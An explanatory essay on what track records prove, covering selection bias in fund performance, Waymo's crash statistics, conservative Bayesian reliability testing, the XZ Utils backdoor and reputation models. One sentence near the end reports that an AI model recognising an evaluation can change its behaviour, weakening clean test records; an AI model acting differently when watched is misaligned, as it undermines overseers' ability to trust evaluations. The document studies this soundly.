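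Luck can easily produce a star of this kind. If the yearly returns of a dozen unskilled funds vary around a benchmark with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, the best of the twelve will beat the benchmark by about 15 points on average. Its expected advantage the following year is zero, an example of regression to the mean.

Luck may not fully explain the reversal. *Star Creation*, a law review article on incubation, reports that some companies subsidize their private funds and stop once the public can buy them. A fund that has just received a flood of new money may also be harder to run well. We can't tell from the size of the reversal alone how much each of these contributed. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that companies also release many funds that did badly in incubation. These tended to be types of fund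 that attract a lot of money anyway, so the companies could still expect to earn fees from them.

Advertising adds another round of selection. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) found that the median performance rank of advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentiles. In their experiments, both novice investors and financial professionals treated advertised returns as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

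### Whether winners win again

If past success reflects lasting skill, winners should keep winning more often than chance would predict. Ganti and colleagues test this by ranking all the funds that existed at the start of a period, including those that later closed, and then tracking the top performers. This table shows how many top-half funds stayed in the top half every year.

| Funds | Number in the top half at the start | Stayed there every year | Expected by chance |
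|---|---|---|---|
| Large-company funds, 2021 to 2025 | 334 | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| All US share funds, 2021 to 2025 | 1,010 | 7.9% | 6.25% |
| Large-company funds, 2023 to 2025 | 338 | 49% | 25% |
| All US share funds, 2023 to 2025 | 1,042 | 49% | 25% |

Ganti and colleagues emphasize the first row and conclude that outperformance tends to come from luck. They also report that none of the 505 funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025, though chance alone would have left only about two. The second row is slightly better than chance, and the last two are much better.

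These comparisons are all less informative than they look, because funds' results, unlike coin tosses, are not independent of one another. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021, 59% stayed there in 2022, but only 7% were still there after 2023. With coin tosses, the figures would have been about 50% and 25%. Many of the funds probably held similar shares, which did well in one market and badly in the next. If so, a few good years for one kind of share, rather than skill in picking companies, could also explain the high figures for 2023 to 2025.

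Over a longer period there is little sign of persistence. Among all US share funds in the top half for the five years to 2020, 30% were in the top half for the next five. The scorecard compares such results with an expected 50%, which seems too harsh. Because 36% of those winners had closed, merged or changed their investment style, chance would have put only about 32% of the original group in the top half. Small-company funds showed a strong reversal, with 58% of the top quarter falling to the bottom quarter. S&P Dow Jones Indices has a commercial interest in the bleak reading, since it earns money by licensing its indexes to funds that compete with active managers. But even on a more generous reading, an investor would have gained little by buying the previous five years' winners.

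### Skill without lasting returns

It is tempting to conclude that fund managers have no skill. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, showed that this doesn't follow. In their model, managers differ in ability, meaning the return above a benchmark that a manager could expect on the first dollar invested. Each further dollar is harder to invest well, because the manager's attention gets stretched and large trades move prices. Investors therefore receive

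$$\text{excess return} = \text{ability} + \text{luck} - \text{cost per dollar} - \text{fee}.$$

Nobody observes a fund manager's ability directly, so everyone estimates it from past returns. Investors put money into a fund when its expected excess return is above zero and take money out when it is below. They stop when the estimated ability equals the cost per dollar plus the fee.

Suppose that a fund charges 1.5% a year and that its other costs per dollar rise by one percentage point for every $100 million it manages. If investors think the manager can earn an excess return of 6.5% before the fee and costs, they will put in $500 million, at which point costs are 5% and the expected excess return after the fee and costs is zero. After a very good year, investors raise their estimate to 7.5% and put in another $100 million, which raises costs to 6% and brings the expected excess return back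 to zero. The manager's annual fees rise from $7.5 million to $9 million, but the new investors can expect no more than they would get from an index fund with the same risk.

A single year's return changes investors' estimate of a manager's ability only slightly. With the values Berk and Green fitted to American data, a new fund would have to beat its benchmark by about 12 percentage points in its first year to raise that estimate by one point. The same values imply that about 80% of managers can earn more than their fees on the first dollar they invest.

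That 80% depends heavily on the assumption that investors interpret records correctly. Berk and Green inferred it from how long funds survive and how strongly money follows returns. If investors are mistaking luck for skill, as the advertising experiments suggest they sometimes do, the same flows of money could occur with much less skill. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also argues that Berk and Green's model mishandles what happens when returns push a fund away from its best size, and offers a different model.

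*Measuring Managerial Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* provides more direct evidence of skill by measuring the value that managers extract from markets instead of the returns that investors receive. It finds that the average fund adds about $2 million a year, and that differences between funds persist for as long as ten years. This fits Berk and Green's central idea, whatever the exact share of skilled managers.

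If they are right, a manager's record can be good evidence of competence without being a reason to buy the fund, because other people have already acted on it. Most track records do not lose their value this way. A surgeon's record would lose its value only if a growing reputation led the surgeon to accept too many patients.

### Being told that a case is untypical

In 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested whether people discount a case when told it is unusual. They used an unflattering story about a woman on welfare and abuse of the system. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, they told some people that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was not, and gave a third group no such information. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that the story made people's attitudes to welfare less positive whether they had heard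 that she was typical or untypical.

The second experiment used a filmed interview with a man viewers believed was a prison guard. Some saw a humane guard and others a brutal one. Viewers' opinions of prison guards in general moved toward the example they had seen, again even when the researchers had told them he was not typical.

Some change of opinion may have been reasonable, since someone who had thought no guard behaved brutally would learn something from one who did, however unusual he was. But an untypical case should shift opinion much less than a typical one, and whether people were told the guard was typical seems to have made little difference.

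Psychologists disagree about how deep this failing goes. *Beware of samples!* argues that people are unable to understand and control for how their samples arose, so biases in a sample carry over into their judgments. Lawson (2009) found more encouraging evidence in experiments about animals with a newly discovered property. People generalized the property fairly widely when the researcher had picked the animals because they belonged to a certain category and then found that they had the property, but very narrowly when the researcher had picked them because they had it.

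Nisbett and colleagues point out that nobody concludes a student is brilliant because of an A+ in an exam where no one scored below A−. In that example people can see the whole class's marks, whereas an investor looking at an advertisement sees only one fund. Perhaps people can allow for selection when someone shows them how it happened, as in the advertising experiments, but rarely think to ask about it.

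### Repairing a selected record

An investor can avoid much of the problem by writing down the names of, say, twenty managers today, along with the measure of success, and checking all twenty in ten years. Nobody can then swap a loser for a winner. But the investor has to wait ten years, and luck still plays a part. In the earlier example, an unskilled manager on the list would still have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect decade. The method also fails if a thousand investors each write down one name and only the luckiest reports the result.

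Researchers working with old data can sometimes get a similar benefit by discarding the part of a record that selection has shaped. Evans found that filtering returns by a fund's age, or by the date it received its ticker symbol (the code investors use to look it up), eliminated the incubation bias, but filtering by size did not. The remaining record is shorter, so chance can affect it more.

Another remedy is to recover the missing cases. Ganti and colleagues can follow closed funds because the University of Chicago's Center for Research in Security Prices keeps them in its database. This corrects the distortion from public funds that later closed, but it can't recover private funds that a company shut down without publishing their returns. Recovered cases may also lack the relevant detail. For example, a harbour's records might show how many ships sank near Samothrace without showing which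 of the drowned had prayed.

When the missing cases can't be recovered, one can still model how someone chose the visible ones. Suppose a firm presents a fund that beat the market five years running. If the firm has no skill and ran only that fund, the chance of such a record is about 3%. If it ran a dozen independent funds and is showing the best, the chance is 32%, and with fifty it is 80%. The model can correct the weight of the evidence only as well as its assumptions allow, and here the result depends almost entirely on how many funds the firm ran, which the firm knows and the investor does not. A firm that refuses to disclose that number gives the investor some reason to assume it is large. The same kind of model applies to a critic who publishes only a company's broken promises.

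## Waymo's driverless cars and the length of a safety record

A fund company can hide its failures, but companies that run driverless cars on American roads have had to report their crashes to the federal government since 2021. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Its record is therefore unusually complete. It is harder to say how long such a record has to be before it supports a rule like "trust these cars".

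### What a clean record proves

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave an early answer, now called the rule of succession. Suppose that something has an unknown chance *q* of succeeding on each trial, and that it has succeeded on all *n* trials so far. The probability that it will succeed on the next one is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^{\,n+1}\,dq}{\int_0^1 q^{\,n}\,dq} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten successes, this is 11/12, or 92%. The rule assumes that *q* never changes, that the trials are independent, and that every value of *q* between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident.

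The assumption about starting beliefs works badly for cars. If each mile is a trial and a death is a failure, it implies a 50% chance that somebody will die in the first mile. Even after a million miles without a death, the rule gives a death rate about 90 times that of human drivers. No sensible person would expect a car to be so dangerous, and it takes an enormous number of miles to outweigh that assumption.

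One can avoid choosing a starting belief by working out how bad a car could be and still have a decent chance of producing the record. If the chance of a death in any mile is *p*, the chance of *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is the "rule of three". After *n* trials without a failure, one can rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*, in the sense that they would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. A surgeon with 200 successful operations and no failures could still have a failure rate of 1.5%.

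Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

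The 95% means that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. This differs from the probability that a fleet with this record is safer than human drivers, which also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safer before it drove those miles.

### The deaths so far

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's distance. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports three fatal collisions by late August 2026, none of them considered Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers ran into the back of empty Waymos. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck the side of a Waymo. The third is apparently the Dallas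 death in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), which happened after June and outside the five areas included in Waymo's mileage, leaving two fatal collisions within the 271.3 million miles.

These deaths should count too, even though the Waymos seem to have done nothing wrong. RAND's human rate includes every death, and many human drivers in fatal crashes did nothing wrong either, so excusing only the driverless cars would bias the comparison in their favor. With two deaths counted, the fleet would need about 580 million miles to pass the same test. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, with a 43% chance of two or fewer. So we can tell almost nothing from the deaths so far about whether Waymo's cars kill people less often than human drivers do.

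This calculation is also slightly unfair to Waymo. When two human-driven cars collide and somebody dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars, but here a death in a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car counts against the Waymo's miles alone. Waymo warns against this kind of mismatch and compares the number of *vehicles* in crashes per mile for both its own cars and human-driven ones.

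A precise estimate of the death rate will take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for their hundred cars. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. The objection to the fleet size is fair, but the required mileage stays the same. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimated that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to March 2026. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take about fifty years, though the fleet is growing.

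### Injuries and airbags

More common outcomes can provide an answer much sooner. Under the rule of three, a clean record becomes informative once an ordinary driver would have been expected to fail about three times. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would be expected to have three in less than a million miles. Three serious-injury crashes would take about 14 million miles.

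Waymo publishes these rates for each area. The table gives crashes per million miles, with Waymo's rate first and the human benchmark second.

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious injury or death | Any injury | Airbag deployed in any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 0.30 / 1.32 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.32 / 1.93 |
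| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 0.28 / 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 0.24 / 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 0.23 / 2.77 |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.29 / 1.61 |

Overall, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer with any injury. It had about 3 of the serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58, and luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, but the Los Angeles record is stronger evidence of safety. At the human rate, one would expect ten serious crashes over Waymo's mileage in Los Angeles but only about two in Atlanta, where an average human driver would have had a 15% chance of having none.

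The human benchmark involves some judgment. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but cannot adjust it for the time of day. Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction.

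Deaths have fallen by a similar proportion only if injuries and deaths occur in roughly the same ratio as they do with human drivers. There may well be fewer deaths per injury, since the cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software would have avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But software can fail in ways that people rarely do. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. Rare failures of that kind could kill people without much affecting the number of ordinary injuries.

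### An outside check

Waymo produced these comparisons itself, so it matters that an outside body reached a broadly similar result. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund, describes its own study. The researchers took crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates. They then excluded about a quarter of the remaining crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there had been no actual crash, which left 736.

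Many of these crashes were trivial. The federal rule had at first covered any physical contact, while human drivers usually report only injuries and substantial damage. The researchers therefore judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted every crash in which an airbag went off, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified, and 64 of those involved Waymos with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, compared with about 222 billion for human drivers in the same places and years.

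Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The researchers could have misjudged which crashes people would report. But at the human rate Waymo would have had about 200 reportable crashes instead of 64, so the researchers would have had to miss about two for every one they counted to erase the difference.

The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Yet in Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that San Francisco's low figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. Either way,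 the percentage for a single city deserves less trust than the overall finding that Waymo's crash rate is lower.

The study could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Cruise had 50 reportable crashes and Zoox 10, but companies do not have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo does. Even this outside check therefore relied on a mileage figure that Waymo chose to publish. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

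### Three rules of trust

The record supports quite well the expectation that Waymo will cause fewer injuries than an average local driver on the surface streets of the cities in the table. Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways for a separate comparison. The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A passenger may want to know how Waymo compares with a sober taxi driver, but the public data isn't good enough to tell. The closest substitute is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92% below that of human drivers in general and 90% below that of people driving recent car models.

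A crash rate also measures only one kind of conduct. Streetsblog USA complains that Waymos have blocked emergency vehicles and driven past school buses. Crash figures include such incidents only if there is a collision, so a city official deciding whether to license the cars would need to consider them separately.

The rule "trust Waymo in a new city" has less support, because that support depends on the number of cities, and there are only five. Human injury rates in the five differ more than threefold, but Waymo's stay between 0.52 and 0.86, so its cars seem to cope about equally well with easy and difficult streets. This is a reason to expect similar results in a sixth city that resembles them. Waymo plans to open in Denver before the end of 2026, according to Westword. Its results there are harder to predict because none of the five cities gets much snow.

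Waymo's record hardly supports the rule "Trust driverless cars," which covers a whole class of companies, only one of which has published enough to judge. The others' known history is mixed. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and Cruise no longer exists. Two notorious cases don't show that other companies' cars are dangerous, but Waymo's miles don't show that they are safe either, because no law of nature makes different companies' software alike in the way that samples of bismuth are alike.

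### Adding what was known beforehand

RAND's calculation takes into account only the miles a car has driven. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability whose message Jones was answering, accepts the conclusion under that assumption but thinks the assumption is unrealistic, because nobody would put a car on the road without precautions that already gave some confidence in it. How much the driving can add to that confidence depends heavily on how much there was to start with.

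Bayesian updating can combine the two, but it normally requires a starting probability for every possible death rate. Nobody has grounds for such detail, and a mathematically convenient guess can decide the answer when deaths are rare. Strigini is one of the authors of a method designed to avoid this, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to driverless cars. It is called conservative Bayesian inference, and works as follows when nobody has died:

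1. The assessor sets a goal for the car, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and states how confident they are that it meets the goal. Suppose they say 90%, on the strength of simulations and checks on the backup safety systems.
2. They do not have to say how the other 10% is spread over worse death rates.
3. Of all the starting beliefs that fit these statements, the method picks the one that will leave the assessor least confident at the end. It puts the whole 90% on a car that only just meets the goal. The whole 10% goes on a car very slightly more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the bad car that is hardest to tell from a good one.
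4. The assessor then updates the odds on the miles driven.

If *p* is the human death rate per mile and *g* is the goal, then after *n* miles without a death

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times e^{(p-g)n}.$$

The second factor is the likelihood ratio. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles. By the same formula, an assessor who started out only 10% confident of this would need 476 million miles, and one who started at 50% would need 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure.

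Starting at 90% therefore saves about 200 million miles of driving, but that figure needs to be justified. A manufacturer's engineers may have good evidence for it. A member of the public who has only the manufacturer's word should probably start lower and ask for a longer record.

On the assumptions above, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the assessor never said how good a good car might be. After a death, the worst case is that a good car would almost never have one, because its death rate would be the lowest the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set that rate at one death per million billion miles, which seems unrealistic for a car that shares the road with people who may run into it while it is standing still. If the lowest possible rate were one death per 92 billion miles, the requirement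 would be about 700 million miles. The word "conservative" can also mislead. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points out that a starting belief that is cautious for one claim need not be cautious for another.

### Miles that are not independent

All of these calculations treat each mile as an independent test, which is doubtful when thousands of cars run the same software. If the software cannot recognise a flooded road, every car in a storm may fail on the same afternoon, after years in which none of them encountered one.

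Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much this can matter. They add a second unknown to the model, the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test, so tests after the first add no information. If the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the failing state, it has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, whether there are ten or ten million.

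If an assessor gives even a small probability to this kind of dependence, conservative confidence in the software rises for a while as tests without failures accumulate, then peaks and sinks towards zero. Good software is still imperfect and should fail at some point in a long enough run. If it never does, it becomes more likely that the tests were too easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), which applies the method to driverless cars, a record with a few failures can eventually justify more confidence than one with none.

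This is a worst-case result, and it would be odd to distrust a car merely because it had never hurt anyone. But a suspiciously clean record is a good reason to check how the data was collected. Waymo's record includes about 180 injury crashes, spread over five areas and several years, so it is not suspiciously clean. Failures evidently happen and get reported.

### New software and new conditions

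Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times, and its total of 271.3 million miles combines the miles driven by every version. The company defends this by saying that dividing the data would leave too few crashes in each part for firm conclusions, and that recent miles make up a larger share of the total. Both points are reasonable, but the combined record is more like that of a series of related drivers than that of one driver. It is better evidence about how well Waymo tests new versions before releasing them than about the safety of any particular version.

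Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a safety record carries over to a new version or a new city. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that the earlier example required, the number of miles the new version needs depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
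|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The new version in the last row needed more testing than the 69 million miles required for a brand new car with a 90% starting confidence. This is because the assessor has no direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, and knows only that it is probably no worse than the old one. A long record of the old version may therefore save less testing than one would expect, unless there are good grounds for thinking that the change is harmless.

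Safety engineers have formal rules for this situation, called "proven in use" arguments, which let a component's past service count towards its approval for a new purpose. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) report that a European railway standard recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for its two highest safety levels. A general standard for electronic safety systems requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for its lowest safety level. Schäbe and Braband argue that such hours count only if the component worked in a similar environment and somebody recorded every failure and all the time in use. They also hold that fixing a bug in a component usually makes it a different component.

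The type of failure may also matter. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that if a log does not distinguish missed hazards from false alarms, even an assessment meant to be cautious can be too optimistic.

If Waymo's cars average 25 miles per hour, they have driven for about 11 million hours, far more than either standard requires. But the rule about bug fixes, taken strictly, would restart the count of hours after almost every update, so a company that kept improving its software could never satisfy it. A workable rule would have to distinguish changes that could affect safety from those that could not, which requires evidence about the software itself as well as its record.

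Conditions can change even if the software does not. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without trouble before the first incident, which would have been far too few to demonstrate even the lowest safety level. One of the faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the fault became more likely to appear as they gained experience.

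The European rocket Ariane 5 reused a guidance system that had never caused a loss on Ariane 4, and the engineers reduced their testing because of that record. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, that speed produced a number too large for the old software to handle, and the guidance computers crashed.

The space shuttle Challenger had no such change in design. Before its last launch, in January 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That was a short record, since 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 12%. The last launch was also 15 degrees colder than any before it, with an air temperature of 36°F. The rubber seals in a booster rocket failed, killing all seven people on board. The commission that investigated found that the seals had shown heat damage or leaks on only 4 of the 21 earlier launches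 at 61°F or above, but on every earlier launch below that temperature. Those colder flights all counted as successes, so counting safe returns would not have revealed the danger.

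## The XZ Utils maintainer: good conduct used to win trust

Unlike Waymo's cars or the shuttle's seals, people sometimes perform well in order to be trusted with something bigger. One volunteer, using the name Jia Tan, spent more than two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a free program that compresses files, and then sabotaged it. The program is widely used, including in the Linux operating system. Its maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into it, was Lasse Collin, who had designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008.

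### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Tan sent the project a first small change in October 2021 and more after that. These early contributions seem to have been fine, even in retrospect, and Collin began accepting them in February 2022.

That April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether a related program still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan might take on a bigger role. The complaints then became harsher. When Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest, Collin replied that he was slow mainly because of long-term mental health problems, and that XZ was an unpaid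 hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing the project to somebody else. At the end of June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

By the end of December 2022, Tan could add code directly, which meant that nobody else had to approve it (The Intercept, 2024). Tan released a version of the program for the first time in March 2023. In February 2024, almost 14 months after getting direct access, Tan hid a back door in the program that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. Tan then urged Linux distributors to adopt the compromised version, as did a "Hans Jansen", who had appeared once before, in 2023, to contribute a change that later turned out to help the attack.

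The programmer Andres Freund found the back door while looking into something else. Freund had noticed odd errors on some test machines, and logins that used too much processor time and took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund announced the discovery on 29 March 2024 in a public message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), when the sabotaged versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux. Freund thought somebody might have broken into Tan's computer, but considered this less likely because Tan had discussed false "fixes" for the errors on several mailing lists. On the same day, Anthony Liguori (2024) advised against trusting even the project's older releases, since Tan had been able to alter them.

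### What the volunteers could see

Collin could read Tan's code and watch Tan answer messages and organise releases, which was good evidence of competence. But Collin could not see who Tan was, why Tan was doing the work, or who was writing as Kumar and Ens. The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, made to push Collin into giving Tan more control. If so, the opinions that seemed to come from several independent people all came from one party.

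Tan's record was much weaker evidence of good will, because an attacker who needed Collin's trust would also have sent sound code and replied politely.

It would be harsh to blame Collin, who was alone, unpaid and unwell, and had a capable person offering to help. Attackers this patient also seemed to be extremely rare. Cox calls this apparently the first serious attack of its kind known in widely used open-source software. But there may be other back doors that nobody has found, and this one came to light because of a half-second delay. The base rate of such attacks is probably also higher for important programs than for open-source projects overall, because an attacker has little reason to spend two years on a program that hardly anyone uses.

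### Sobel's friend and enemy

The economist Joel Sobel had analysed this kind of behaviour decades earlier, in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his models, one party must repeatedly decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. The other party may be a friend, who is always honest, or an enemy with opposed interests. According to the summary in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

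The enemy compares the gain from cheating now with the expected gain from still being trusted later. The enemy behaves honestly while the stakes are low, because being trusted later is worth more, and cheats once an occasion is valuable enough.

This describes Tan's conduct quite well, including its timing. In early 2024 other developers were preparing, for unrelated reasons, a change to Linux that would apparently have made the back door useless. In Sobel's terms, this reduced the expected gain from waiting, and Cox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that it hurried the attacker.

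How much a good record at low stakes should reassure anyone depends on what enemies do at low stakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new partner is an enemy, and the partner is then honest in ten low-stakes rounds. If *h* is the chance that an enemy is honest in any one of these rounds, Bayesian updating gives

$$\text{odds of an enemy} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times h^{10}.$$

| How often enemies cheat at low stakes | Chance of an enemy after ten honest rounds |
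|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| In 1% of rounds | 9.1% |
| In 10% of rounds | 3.7% |
| In half of rounds | 0.01% (about 1 in 9,200) |

The partner's record is identical in all four rows. Suppose that in the eleventh round the trusting party would gain $1,000 from a friend but lose $100,000 to an enemy, who would certainly cheat. Trusting the partner then has an expected loss of $9,100 in the first row and an expected gain of about $990 in the last.

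People seldom know which row applies to them. Suppose half of all enemies never cheat at low stakes, while the other half cheat in half of the rounds. Ten honest rounds then reduce the chance that someone is an enemy from 10% to 5.3%, and a thousand more would hardly reduce it further. Nearly all the impatient enemies have cheated by then, so almost all the remaining risk comes from patient ones, whose records look the same as an honest person's.

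Good conduct earns extra trust only if observers think that an enemy would probably have misbehaved by now. If everyone expected enemies to be perfectly honest at low stakes, such honesty could preserve a reputation but never improve it. Presumably the people who watched Tan's work did not imagine an enemy who would fix bugs for two years.

A record from testing has the same weakness if the party can tell it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that recognising an evaluation can change an AI model's behaviour. A clean test record from such a model is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

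### The case for reputation

Reputations are still useful. Strangers trade with each other all the time, usually without trouble, and economists have a good explanation. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published models of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. The store would do better in any single town by sharing the market than by starting a price war. If competitors were sure of this, they would enter every town.

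But if the competitors think there is a small chance that the owner likes price wars, even an owner who dislikes them will fight the early competitors to keep the others guessing, and the others will stay away. The pretence breaks down only towards the last few towns, when there is little left to protect.

That owner wants a reputation for aggression, but the same reasoning applies to honesty. A dishonest seller who expects many more customers will treat the current one fairly if customers think some sellers are honest by nature and would leave any seller who turned out to be dishonest. Customers don't need to know which sellers are honest. Sobel likewise argues that reputation can support long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

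Morris distinguishes two benefits of paying attention to an adviser's past advice. It makes a bad adviser behave better (the discipline effect), and it helps the listener find out which advisers are bad (the sorting effect). These benefits can conflict. If discipline is perfect, good and bad advisers act alike, so the listener can't tell them apart by their records. This is harmless while the discipline lasts, but it becomes dangerous when an adviser can gain more from a single betrayal than their reputation is worth, because the listener can't see that from a clean record.

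Morris also shows that concern for reputation can lead good advisers to give dishonest advice. In one example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. Saying so would make a policy maker more likely to suspect the scientist of racism and discount their advice on other matters. The scientist may therefore recommend a policy they think is mistaken, just to keep their influence over later decisions. When advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information.

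### What a good name is worth on eBay

A reputation can discipline people only if they would be worse off without it. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured a reputation's value in *The value of reputation on eBay*, the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards. On eBay, a seller's score was the number of buyers who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback. Swanson's score was above 2,000, with only one negative.

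Swanson opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. A random device chose which lot in each pair to sell under the established name and which under a new one. Pricing mistakes spoiled two pairs, leaving 198. The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names sold 56%. After adjustment for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more to the established name, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 18%.

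The public score may not explain the whole difference. People who had left feedback for Swanson before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established name's lots, compared with 11% for the new names. Some of them may have relied on their own past dealings instead of the score.

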